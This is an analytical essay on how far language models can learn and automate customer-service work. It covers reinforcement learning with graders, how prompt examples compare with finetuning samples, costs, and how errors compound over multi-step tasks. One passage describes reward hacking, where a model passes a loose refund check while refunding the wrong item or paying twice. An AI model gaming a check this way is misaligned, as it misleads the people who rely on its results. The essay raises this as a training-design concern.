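The law describes models that learn to predict text, first in general and then of a particular kind. Since late 2024, developers have added a large amount of reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, explain that a developer writes a prompt and a grader, usually a program or another language model with a list of criteria. The grader scores the model's attempts at the task, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. OpenAI's o1 started this trend with mathematics and programming,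 where a program can check the answer.

Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models trained this way brought a large improvement in performance from the end of 2024. He adds that developers still heavily use human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. Current models are therefore trained to produce likely text, answers that people like and results that pass a check.

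A task that is rare on the internet can still be close to what a model was trained on, because developers can create training examples themselves. Hardly anyone writes in a cipher with a shift of 12, but a program can produce a million such messages and mark every answer, so a developer could train a model to be good at it. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests programming in five obscure languages, which have between 340 and more than 60,000 times fewer projects on the code-sharing site GitHub than Python has. The benchmark relies on developers having no reason to train on these languages, and the paper argues that they have too little commercial use to make training worth the money. Developers do have a reason to train on refunds, because many companies would pay for a model that handles them.

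Resemblance to the text a model was trained on still matters, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a task at least 2% to 3% of the time before they used that task for training. If a task is so unlike anything the model has seen that it never succeeds, reinforcement learning can't teach it that task, even with a perfect grader.

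If checkable tasks have moved closer to what models are trained on, models should have improved more on them than on other work. Some of the evidence fits. Reasoning models have an advantage on logical and quantitative problems, though they also seemed better at understanding other minds, which is much harder to check. METR found longer time horizons for coding than for visual computer use. Neither comparison separates the effect of checkable answers from other causes, such as how much training each subject received. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't improve other abilities as much. This also suggests uneven gains, but it is one person's impression.

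### Which work can a program check?

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* tries to say which tasks developers could train models on in this way. Tasks that require a body score zero. For the rest, a language model gives ratings from 1 to 10 on eight questions, including how well the result can be verified, whether a computer can simulate the setting, how much the cases vary, how many decisions follow one another and how quickly feedback arrives. The score is

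index = (average rating − 1) / 9 × 100.

Data entry keyers have the highest average score of any occupation, 76. Order clerks score 74, and insurance claims clerks 70. Like handling refunds, this work is digital and follows written rules. Verification and variety are the main weaknesses across all non-physical tasks, with average ratings of 5.2 and 4.4.

The index also gives some evidence that being trainable differs from being suited to a language model. When physical tasks are excluded, its correlation across occupations with Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings of exposure is −0.10, which is close to zero. Power plant operators rank high on the index because instruments record the results of their work, but low on exposure because little of that work is text. Musicians and chief executives rank low on the index and high on exposure.

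This is weaker evidence than a measured gain in performance. The scores are a language model's opinions about what is feasible now or could be within five years, and the researchers have not yet compared them with the automation companies achieve. Averaging also hides obstacles. A task rated 8 on seven questions and 1 on verification would score 68, well above the average of 52 for non-physical tasks, even though nobody could tell the model whether it had succeeded. Such uneven ratings are probably unusual, since most of the eight tend to rise and fall together. The separate ratings are more useful for Finnveden's purpose than the overall score.

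An evaluator can adjust the subtask grades in the example of the customer with the cracked kettle by asking whether each subtask resembles ordinary text and whether a program could check the result.

| Subtask | Resembles internet text? | Can a program check the result? | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand what the customer wants | Yes, people complain online all the time | Only if a person has labelled the message | None |
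| Find the order and the rule | The reading does, the order system doesn't | Yes, against the right order number | Small |
| Decide whether the rule allows a refund | Yes, for a common kind of rule | Yes in clear cases, no for the kettle that cracked on first use | Small in clear cases |
| Make the refund in the company's system | Hardly | Yes, from the order's record | Large before such training, smaller after it |
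| Choose what to do next | Little, since few people write down each step they take | Partly, from how the case ended | Large |

The adjustment for making the refund has changed the most since 2020. Clicking through an order system is nothing like continuing a web page, so by Finnveden's original standard it would have needed a lot of finetuning. But the result is easy to check. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes the training of a model that operates computer programs, sets out what such a task needs: a fixed starting state E₀, an example of the finished state E*, and a checking program R, with

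R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1.

For the kettle, the check should fail before the refund and pass once the record shows the customer has her money back. That isn't enough, because a program that only looks for some refund on the account would meet this condition and still reward a model that refunded the wrong item or paid twice. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a stage that tests whether the check matches the instruction. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked resistance to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task, as the most important quality of a training task.

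Developers are already training models on similar work. Barber and Denain report strong growth in training tasks such as updating customer records and filing expense reports, often in copies of commercial software. According to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Meta has begun recording its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens for training. This should bring widely used order systems closer to what models have been trained on. An unusual system built by the shop itself would still be less similar. One researcher also told Barber and Denain that many of the software copies are too buggy to be useful.

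The choosing subtask keeps its large adjustment because it differs from the model's training in both ways. Little text shows a representative deciding that a case needs a colleague. A program can check whether the case ended with the right refund, but the right refund doesn't prove that each step was sensible, and it is often a matter of opinion whether a doubtful claim needed a colleague.

### Does a model only continue found text?

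The language researcher who debated with Finnveden thought that distance from the training objective did more than increase the amount of data needed. GPT-3's output depended on what was likely as text, and the researcher thought this might keep it below human performance. Finnveden replied that a model trained on people's use of language would, in the limit, become a perfect model of the average person in that text. It could then do every task about as well as that person, but not much better. He thought it was unclear how fast prediction would improve with more parameters and data, and in what order models would master different tasks.

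The researcher objected that the training text comes from many different processes and doesn't record people receiving random instructions and carrying them out. A model can only treat a prompt as the beginning of a document that somebody might have written. This works well when similar documents exist. But a short description with a few examples never fully specifies a task. People fill the gaps using their long experience of working out what others mean, whereas GPT-3 filled them with whatever would be a plausible continuation, so in unusual cases its answer could depend on small details of the prompt. The researcher also thought that rare and difficult situations don't appear often enough in the training text for a model to learn much from them.

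*Embers of Autoregression* supports the researcher's description of how models of that period behaved. A model that turns an unlikely sentence into a fluent but wrong one is reproducing patterns from its training text instead of following the instruction. The experiments don't refute Finnveden's claim about the limit, because neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 was a perfect predictor. They do suggest, in answer to his question about order, that models master common tasks with likely answers first.

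Much of the argument is out of date because training has changed. The researcher had said that developers could control the data to include rare situations, but that this would be training on a huge number of tasks and no longer language modelling. Developers now do something close to that with graded tasks and human feedback, so the argument about found text describes only part of a model's training. Finnveden had mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback as a possibility. His ceiling at the level of the average person no longer applies to tasks whose results can be checked. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* notes that a model rewarded for correct results can in principle become better than the best workers, since it doesn't have to imitate them.

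Two parts of the researcher's case have held up better. The results for o1 show that how likely a piece of text is could still influence a model after reinforcement learning, at least in 2024. The difficulty of saying exactly what you want also remains, because someone at the shop has to write the grader's criteria.

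## How many finetuning samples is an example in the prompt worth?

Finnveden's last obstacle is comparing 50 prompt examples in the exact format of the question with about 5,000 finetuning samples from similar but not identical situations. If a model answers questions as hard as the refund decision after seeing 50 examples, the owner still needs to know whether finetuning on 5,000 of the shop's closed cases would bring a model to the same level.

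The 50 examples and the 5,000 samples differ in three ways:

- Number. The owner has 100 times as many samples.
- Match of format. Each prompt example gives a message, a rule and the answer "refund" or "no refund", exactly like the question that follows. A closed case is a conversation in which the decision comes somewhere between a greeting and an apology.
- Match of situation. The prompt examples may all concern goods damaged in delivery. The closed cases also cover late parcels, wrong sizes and expired vouchers.

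An evaluator who converts only the number will expect too much of the closed cases. But the number is the easiest to measure, and most of the research is about it.

### Reading a conversion off two learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of examples it has seen. To convert prompt examples into finetuning samples, an evaluator needs one curve for prompting and one for finetuning. She picks a point on the prompting curve and looks on the finetuning curve for the number of samples that gives the same error.

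Suppose finetuning leaves an error of 40% at 100 samples, and the error then falls as a power of the number of samples, n:

error(n) = 40% × (n / 100)^−b

The finetuned model matches a few-shot error of e when

n = 100 × (40% / e)^(1/b).

If the model gets 15% of answers wrong with 50 examples in its prompt and b = 0.3, then n = 100 × 2.67^3.33, or about 2,600. Each prompt example is then worth about 50 finetuning samples, and 5,000 well-matched cases would be more than enough. If b = 0.2, n rises to about 13,500, and 5,000 cases would be far too few.

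These numbers are invented, but they show how much a small error in measurement matters. A few-shot error of 14% instead of 15%, a difference within the noise of a small test, raises the estimate from 2,600 samples to 3,300. The formula also assumes that enough data would bring the error to zero. If a faulty answer key keeps the error from falling below 5%, more data shrinks only the part above 5%, and a few-shot error of 15% corresponds to about 6,500 samples.

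How fast finetuning improves therefore matters a great deal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, measured this for translation and summarisation, using models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters. They fitted

loss = A × X^−α × D^−β + E,

where D is the number of finetuning examples, X is the size of the model, A is a constant and E is the loss that remains however much data the model gets. They compared finetuning all of a model's parameters with cheaper methods such as LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small number of added parameters. The last column follows from the fitted exponents.

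| Work | β, all parameters | β, LoRA | Extra data needed to halve the loss above E, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.15 | 0.081 | about 100 times |
| English to Chinese | 0.14 | 0.025 | about 140 times |
| Summarisation | 0.087 | 0.03 | about 2,900 times |

This evidence suggests that finetuning improves slowly with more data. If the error in the invented example fell with an exponent of 0.15, finetuning would need about 69,000 samples to match a few-shot error of 15%. But the exponents describe loss, and the rate of wrong answers may not fall equally slowly. The shop's 5,000 cases are also below the range Zhang and colleagues tested, which started at 8,000 examples for LoRA and 100,000 for finetuning all parameters.

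A larger model helped more than extra data. For English-to-German translation, the fitted formula implies that doubling the model's size removes about 30% of the loss above E, while doubling the finetuning data removes about 10%. An owner with a fixed budget might do better to pay for a stronger model than to label more cases.

### What is a written instruction worth?

The best-known conversion measures the value of a written prompt, not of the examples in it. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) finetuned RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model, in two ways. In one, a newly added output layer chose a category for each text. In the other, a written question followed the text, and the model filled in a blank with a word such as "yes" or "no". They trained both versions on the same labelled samples, from 10 up to the full dataset, in 1,892 runs.

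Le Scao and Rush measured the average horizontal gap between the two curves over the range of accuracies that both versions reached. They calculated it by dividing the area between the curves in that range by the height of the range. The gap is how many more samples, on average, the version without a prompt needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Test | What the model decides | What the prompt was worth, in samples |
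|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one statement follows from another | 3,506 ± 536 |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 752 ± 46 |
| RTE | Whether one statement follows from another | 282 ± 34 |
| CB | Whether one statement follows from another | 90 ± 2 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | −424 ± 74 |

MNLI, RTE and CB test roughly the same skill, but the prompt was worth almost 40 times as many training examples on MNLI as on CB. Part of the reason may be that MNLI has 392,702 training examples and CB has only 250, so the prompt's measured worth on CB could not reach the thousands. An evaluator therefore can't apply a single conversion for "judging whether a statement follows from a text" to the refund rule.

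Le Scao and Rush also measured the effect of the written question separately from that of the answer words. They replaced "yes" and "no" with random first names, which the model had to learn to use as answers. On CB, meaningful answer words accounted for 78 of the 90 samples that the prompt was worth. On MNLI, they were worth 150 ± 252 samples, which is indistinguishable from zero. A familiar format helps a lot when samples are scarce, but a model with thousands of samples can learn an odd one. For the shop, a messy format in the closed cases is therefore a smaller problem than it looks, if the format is consistent.

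The instruction in this experiment was present during finetuning, so its value adds to that of the samples. The subtitle of *Programming by Backprop* (2025) similarly claims that an instruction is worth 100 examples in finetuning. The owner should keep the refund rule in the model's input even if she finetunes.

### Matching a prompted model with a small finetuned one

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) came closer to Finnveden's question in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*. They finetuned two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, on growing numbers of labelled samples to find how many it took for one of them to outperform the best larger model given only a prompt. The larger models included GPT-4o mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. When the prompts included examples, the researchers used whatever number worked best.

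They repeated each finetuning experiment 100 times and the others 20 times, because results vary with the choice of samples and other random factors. The last column gives the number of samples at which the finetuned model still performs better when it has a typical bad run and the alternative has a typical good one.

| Task | To match a prompt without examples | To match a prompt with examples | To match it reliably |
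|---|---|---|---|
| What a user is asking for (SNIPS, 7 categories) | 30 | 50 | Never |
| Type of question (TREC, 6 categories) | 30 | 250 | 600 |
| Topic of a news item (AG News, 4 categories) | 40 | 300 | 800 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) | 350 | 375 | 700 |
| Yes-or-no question about a passage (BoolQ) | 4,250 | 5,000 | Never |
| Whether a review is positive (SST2) | 350 | 9,000 | 20,000 |

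Finnveden's guess of 5,000 samples is right for BoolQ but 100 times too high for SNIPS. Tasks with two possible answers needed far more samples than tasks with several categories. Pecher and colleagues also found that a general model is much harder to overtake if it was trained on the dataset, which raises the number of samples needed without making the prompt examples more useful.

The table compares different models, so it mixes the value of examples with the advantage of being larger. It is still useful to a company choosing between its own small model and a large rented one. A middle option in the same study was to finetune models to follow an instruction for the task, and these models did almost as well with 10 labelled samples as with the full dataset.

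*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a much higher rate: three prompt examples matched tuning on 5,000 instances, or almost 1,700 samples per example. But the prompted models got worse as examples were added, with a sharp drop beyond 900, while tuning kept improving. The rate therefore holds at only one point on the curves, and multiplying it by 50 would not give the value of 50 prompt examples.

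Adding more examples to a prompt doesn't always help. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) describes findings that extra examples can add noise and dilute the useful ones, especially in smaller models. Choosing examples well can matter more than adding them. *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022) reports that performance usually levels off at 100 or 300 carefully selected examples. Careful selection helped prompting but not finetuning, so 50 carefully selected prompt examples are worth more finetuning samples than 50 random ones.

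### The same examples in the prompt and in training

A purer comparison uses the same examples to prompt and to finetune the same model. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach et al., 2023) did this with 16 examples and seven sizes of Meta's OPT model, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Finetuning and prompting gave similar accuracy on new questions from the same dataset, so by this measure one example in the prompt is worth about one finetuning sample.

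OPT's 2,048-token input limited the study to 32 examples in the prompt, so it can't show what happens with hundreds. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) used models with much longer inputs and put thousands of examples in the prompt. One of its datasets, Banking-77, resembles the start of a customer-service case. The model reads a bank customer's message and picks one of 77 labels, such as "lost or stolen card". The average example takes 27 tokens, so 1,000 fit easily.

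Going from 10 to 1,000 examples in the prompt raised the score of a long-input version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 percentage points over five such datasets. With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA finetuning of the same model. Finetuning all parameters gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in the prompt. On the dataset with the most labels, 151, neither kind of finetuning beat prompting with the same number of examples. Agarwal and colleagues, in a study that Bertsch and colleagues cite, also found that Google's Gemini 1.5 improved with many examples at both sorting and writing text.

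Bertsch and colleagues investigated why so many examples help. When they split the examples into small groups and kept each group from influencing how the model processed the others, accuracy barely fell. They conclude that the model mainly looks up the examples most similar to the new message, rather than working out a better general rule. Consistent with this, picking similar examples for each message raised accuracy on Banking-77 by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt and by 4.9 points with 1,500.

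If so, the value of 50 prompt examples depends on whether one of them resembles the new request. Without any finetuning, software can search all 5,000 closed cases for the few most similar to a new message and put only those in the prompt. This makes Finnveden's conversion less important than it was in 2020.

Stronger models gained less from extra examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 improved with more than the usual handful but soon levelled off, and some of the gain came from learning the answer format, specifically which labels were allowed.

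Earlier studies disagreed about whether finetuning or prompting works better. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) attribute this to unequal comparisons. Some studies used different model sizes or numbers of examples for the two methods, and others stopped finetuning after one pass through the data. Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models on invented languages, whose sentences are strings of symbols that follow a fixed grammar. No model could have seen these languages before, and a program can check whether any string follows the grammar.

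The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a valid string than to one with a single mistake, so guessing gives 0.5. With enough finetuning samples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average score for a family of models ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Newer models weren't always better. For example, Llama-2-7B learned more from its prompt than Llama-3.1-8B.

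The number of finetuning samples that a prompt example is worth thus depends on the model as well as the task. All 18 models had at most 13 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow instructions, so the current leading models may differ less from one another. Evaluators should still not apply one model's figure to another.

### When new cases differ from the examples

Finnveden distrusted the benchmark scores of finetuned models because such models can learn shortcuts that fail on new cases. Mosbach and colleagues tested for these shortcuts by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then giving them pairs designed to catch a model that only counts shared words. For example, "The customer paid the courier" doesn't imply "The courier paid the customer".

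The smallest finetuned models relied on the shortcut, but large ones often did as well on the trick questions as on ordinary ones. On RTE, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on the trick questions after finetuning than with the same 16 examples in its prompt, while the 30-billion-parameter model scored 2 points lower. Finetuning a large model on a few examples doesn't seem to make it rely on shortcuts more than prompting does. However, this experiment used at most 128 examples, and Finnveden was worried about models trained on 125,000.

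The results varied a lot between runs, and many of the good ones relied on choosing the version of the model that scored best on the trick questions. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 unusual examples were enough to identify the versions that generalised well, so the owner could keep 50 odd requests out of the training data and use them to choose a version.

Ghosh and colleagues changed the rules of a grammar one at a time, so they could measure how far each new language was from the training data. Finetuned models had an advantage when the test language matched their training samples, but did about as well as prompted models on the altered languages. Both did well only on the closest altered language, in which a single rule had changed.

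So an evaluator can't count every imperfect match as a fixed fraction of a sample, such as half, because near matches may be worth almost as much as exact ones and distant ones almost nothing. If 5% of the shop's 5,000 cases concern damage in delivery, she has 250 close matches for the cracked kettle, but she may have fewer than ten for a kettle that cracked on first use.

Prompting has a clearer advantage when the model must use a fact in a new way. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in the prompt or through finetuning. One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". After finetuning on sentences that put the name first, the model almost never picked the right name when given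 only the description. With the whole dataset in its prompt, it picked the right name almost every time.

Handling a refund can require the same reversal. Suppose the finetuning samples include the fact that the lid of the shop's K20 kettle cracks when hot. If a customer describes the crack without naming the kettle, the model has to go from the fault to the product. Lampinen and colleagues found that prompting had a similar but smaller advantage when the model had to combine two facts, and in early tests where it had to apply an unfamiliar procedure. Neither prompting nor finetuning did well on categories that had only one fact in the data.

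To fix this, they had the model read the data in its prompt and write out what followed from it, then added these conclusions to the finetuning set. Finetuning on the enlarged set often beat prompting. The owner could use this method to turn one policy document into many samples, but any wrong conclusions would end up in the training data too.

### Reinforcement finetuning with very few problems

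None of these conversions covers reinforcement learning, where one problem can supply any number of graded attempts. If a developer has the model try one problem 100 times in each of 500 rounds, the grader scores 50,000 attempts, and counting them as "one sample" greatly understates the compute used in training.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) used only one training problem. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. The choice of problem mattered more than the number of problems, since training on a single problem beat training on larger datasets, and an artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one.

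A mathematics problem contains no biology, so the model must already have known the biology it used. Training most likely drew out an existing ability, perhaps by making the model work through questions more carefully. Researchers can test this by having the original model try a task many times. If it succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts before training and 70 of 100 afterwards, training has mostly made an existing solution more frequent. If it succeeds only after training, having failed thousands of attempts before, a new skill is more plausible. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives an intermediate answer in its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", where the base model is the one before reinforcement learning. The answer is intermediate because a few changed decisions can be enough to turn a failed attempt into a success.

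The distinction affects how many problems a job needs. At a success rate of 2%, about the minimum that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%, so a developer can get started by adding attempts. More attempts won't reveal that this particular shop requires a photograph for claims above a certain amount. One good problem might teach a model to check delivery dates every time, but the model has to learn the photograph requirement from a written rule or from graded cases where it matters.

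### Samples for the refund request

For the customer with the cracked kettle, the evaluator can now ask what data each subtask would need.

| Subtask | Nearest measured conversion | What the owner could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the customer wants | 50 finetuning samples matched prompting with examples on SNIPS | A few examples of each kind of request |
| Find the order and the rule | None in samples, but models use facts more flexibly from the prompt | The rule itself, in the prompt |
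| Decide whether the rule allows a refund | 375 to 9,000 samples on tests with two possible answers | Closed cases, rewritten as facts, rule and decision |
| Make the refund in the company's system | None | A copy of the order system in which a program can grade attempts |
| Choose what to do next | None | Cases that the representative handed over, with her reasons |

The refund decision has the widest range because it has two possible answers, as did the tests that needed the most samples in Pecher and colleagues' study. Rewriting the closed cases would fix their format, but few of them would match a request like the one about the kettle that cracked on first use. For that kind of request, writing down a rule would help the owner more than looking for more samples.

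For the choosing subtask, however, even 5,000 closed cases may contain few usable samples, because most record what the representative did but not what else she considered doing. The owner would have to start collecting her reasons now.

### What the samples cost

Converting prompt examples into finetuning samples is only useful if somebody is willing to pay for the samples. In *Beyond AI exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which tasks are cost-effective to automate with computer vision, meaning software that recognises things in images. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates the cost of automating more than 420 O\*NET tasks this way. It rates each task by the number of separate things the software must recognise and the number of categories for each. For example, one task might need 20 judgements with two possible answers each, while identifying an animal's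 species needs one judgement with 500 possible answers.

Many of these tasks also include work that doesn't involve vision, so the estimates count only the share of time that workers spend looking at things. A version of ChatGPT produced the initial ratings, which have the same weakness as other ratings by language models.

The same reasoning works for text. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 refund requests a year, and the representative spends three minutes on each and costs $20 an hour. The work then costs $10,000 a year. Suppose also that checking and rewriting a closed case costs $2, and that the finetuning error follows the earlier curve, with a 40% error at 100 samples and b = 0.3.

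| Error the owner accepts | Samples needed | Cost of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,600 | $5,200 |
| 5% | 102,400 | about $205,000 |
| 1% | 22 million | about $44 million |

At a 15% error rate, the shop would recover the cost of the samples in about six months but make 1,500 wrong decisions a year. At 5%, the samples would cost as much as 20 years of the representative's work on refunds, and the shop would need more than ten years to receive enough requests to supply them. A retailer with the same model and learning curve but 100 times as many requests would save $1 million a year and recover the $205,000 in two and a half months.

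Automating only part of the work changes the costs and savings. Suppose 80% of the requests are clear, and the error on those is 10% at 100 samples. With the same exponent, about 1,000 samples would reduce it to 5%. The samples would cost $2,000, and automating the clear requests would save up to $8,000 a year, as long as something reliably separates them from the rest.

All these figures assume that a business must train a system for its own task, and general-purpose models have weakened that assumption. A model that already handles clear refunds from a written rule and a few examples needs no finetuning samples, though the owner still needs labelled cases to test it. A model with a 1% error rate would answer 300 randomly chosen cases without a mistake only about 5% of the time, so 300 correct answers in a row are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. At $2 each, these cases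 cost $600, compared with $44 million for training to the same standard on the invented curve.

Putting examples in the prompt moves the expense from training to use. If an example of a refund case takes 1,000 tokens, 50 of them add 50,000 tokens to every request. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that adds five cents per request, or $500 a year for the shop and $50,000 for the large retailer. Providers can reduce this by storing the processed examples, but each new message still requires some computation over them. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that finetuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when the cost per request matters most. The retailer might therefore finetune a model that already works well enough with a prompt, to make it cheaper to run.

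## If every subtask can be done, can the whole job be automated?

If a model does well on each of the five refund subtasks, Finnveden's rule suggests that it can handle the whole request. But the customer with the cracked kettle gets her money back only if all five go right, so even a small error rate on each subtask can still cause many requests to fail.

### Multiplying the success rates

If the subtasks succeed or fail independently, the chance that the whole request goes right is the product of their success rates.

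| Success rate of each step | Five steps all right | Fifty steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

To reach Finnveden's 99% success rate on whole requests, a model needs a success rate of 99.8% on each of five subtasks or 99.98% on each of fifty steps. Fifty steps is realistic if the evaluator counts every click in the order system.

Failures on different subtasks are rarely independent, however. If each of the five subtasks fails on 10% of requests, the model handles 90% of requests correctly when the failures all fall on the same requests, and 50% when no two fall on the same one. The actual rate is usually between these, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose the model gets each subtask right 99% of the time on four requests out of five, and 54% of the time on the fifth. Its average is still 90% per subtask, but it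 handles 77% of requests correctly, compared with 59% if failures were independent.

Error correction also raises the success rate. Suppose the model notices 80% of its mistakes and retries those steps, with the same chance of success as before. A step that succeeded 90% of the time then succeeds 97.2% of the time, and five such steps all succeed 87% of the time. For fifty steps at 99% each, the chance that all succeed rises from 61% to 90%. Retrying helps less if the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and a model that misread the customer's message may well misread it again.

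One error can also cause others. If the model opens the wrong order, it will probably apply the rule to the wrong date and refund the wrong item. These later errors make the failure more expensive and harder to undo, but they don't lower the share of requests that go right, because the request had already failed at the first mistake. Since errors can carry over in this way, the evaluator should multiply each subtask's success rate when everything before it has gone right. Benchmark questions are suitable for measuring these rates because they normally start from correct information.

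### Can models combine steps they can do separately?

Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that a model can do a step as well in a sequence as it can alone. In 2022, Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions that required combining two facts, and the models often failed even when they knew both. For example, a model may know who wrote a book and when that author was born, but give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the book's author. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines this compositionality gap as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combination wrong, and reports the gap in newer models as well, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

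In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied much longer sequences. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or factual knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs by the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% would have been.

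The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone had some effect. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They suggest that a model trained to continue text will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, handled the length well but were still less accurate after errors.

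Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem: their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single turn. Without reasoning, none of the large models tested could add more than six numbers at once with 80% accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

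These lengths follow from a simple formula. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects itself, the number of steps it can do with an overall success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model with 99% accuracy per step can do about 69 steps before its chance of having made no errors falls to 50%, and one with 99.9% accuracy can do about 693. On a benchmark of single questions, the second model would score less than one percentage point higher.

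Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. An order system offers many possible actions at each point, and the right number of steps depends on the plan. They also found that earlier errors led to later ones in more realistic tests, where models browsed a mock shop or answered questions using tools. Asking a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem, but deleting earlier turns reduced it. The shop should therefore start a new conversation for each customer, so that a mistake in the morning doesn't affect refunds for the rest of the day.

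The older failures persist mainly in models that answer without reasoning first. But even models that reason first still fail more often on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

### How does success fall as tasks get longer?

METR's time horizons show this decline, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests a simple explanation. A model may have a constant hazard rate, which means that its chance of failing in the next minute of work, measured in human time, is the same however much it has already done. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, so a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

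Under this rule, the horizon at 80% success is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is a seventh, and the 99% horizon is a seventieth. Ord thought the pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that models were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, that would mean 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord noted that mixing the results of people with different abilities could produce the same effect.

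In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, failures become less frequent as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and mostly around 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

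This makes a big difference to short tasks such as refunds. If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a request takes the representative three minutes, the model would succeed 99.1% of the time with k = 1. With k = 0.6, it would succeed 95.1% of the time and make more than five times as many mistakes. METR's own curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives a third estimate, since its 99% horizons are about 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". The owner couldn't use a model's published horizon to work out how reliable it would be on refunds, even if refunds resembled METR's mostly technical tasks.

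Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve doesn't show what happens during a task. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing per minute on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. The average failure rate starts at 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes, it has dropped to 1.5% because almost all the surviving attempts are at the easier tasks, although the model is no less likely to fail on either kind of task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay.

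Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations, because attempts agree more often if tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Zhao used METR's records of repeated attempts and found no evidence that the hazard falls over the course of a task. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the estimates suggested that it rises, but in the newer release this depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The paper is also a preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

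One figure Zhao cites from other researchers is useful even without this theory. When METR ran a model several times on the same task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A model that fails once on a task is therefore likely to fail again, so retrying will help less than the earlier calculation suggests. Sending the hard requests to the representative should help more than retrying.

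### How reliable does the model have to be?

The language researcher who debated with Finnveden expected companies to demand very high accuracy, partly because when a machine makes the decisions, all the responsibility for mistakes falls on the people who built and run it. Ordinary software also relies on each component working exactly as specified, so one wrong output can cause disproportionate damage further on. The researcher suspected that for many tasks, either automation would be worthwhile only with nearly perfect models, or models were already accurate enough and something else was preventing automation.

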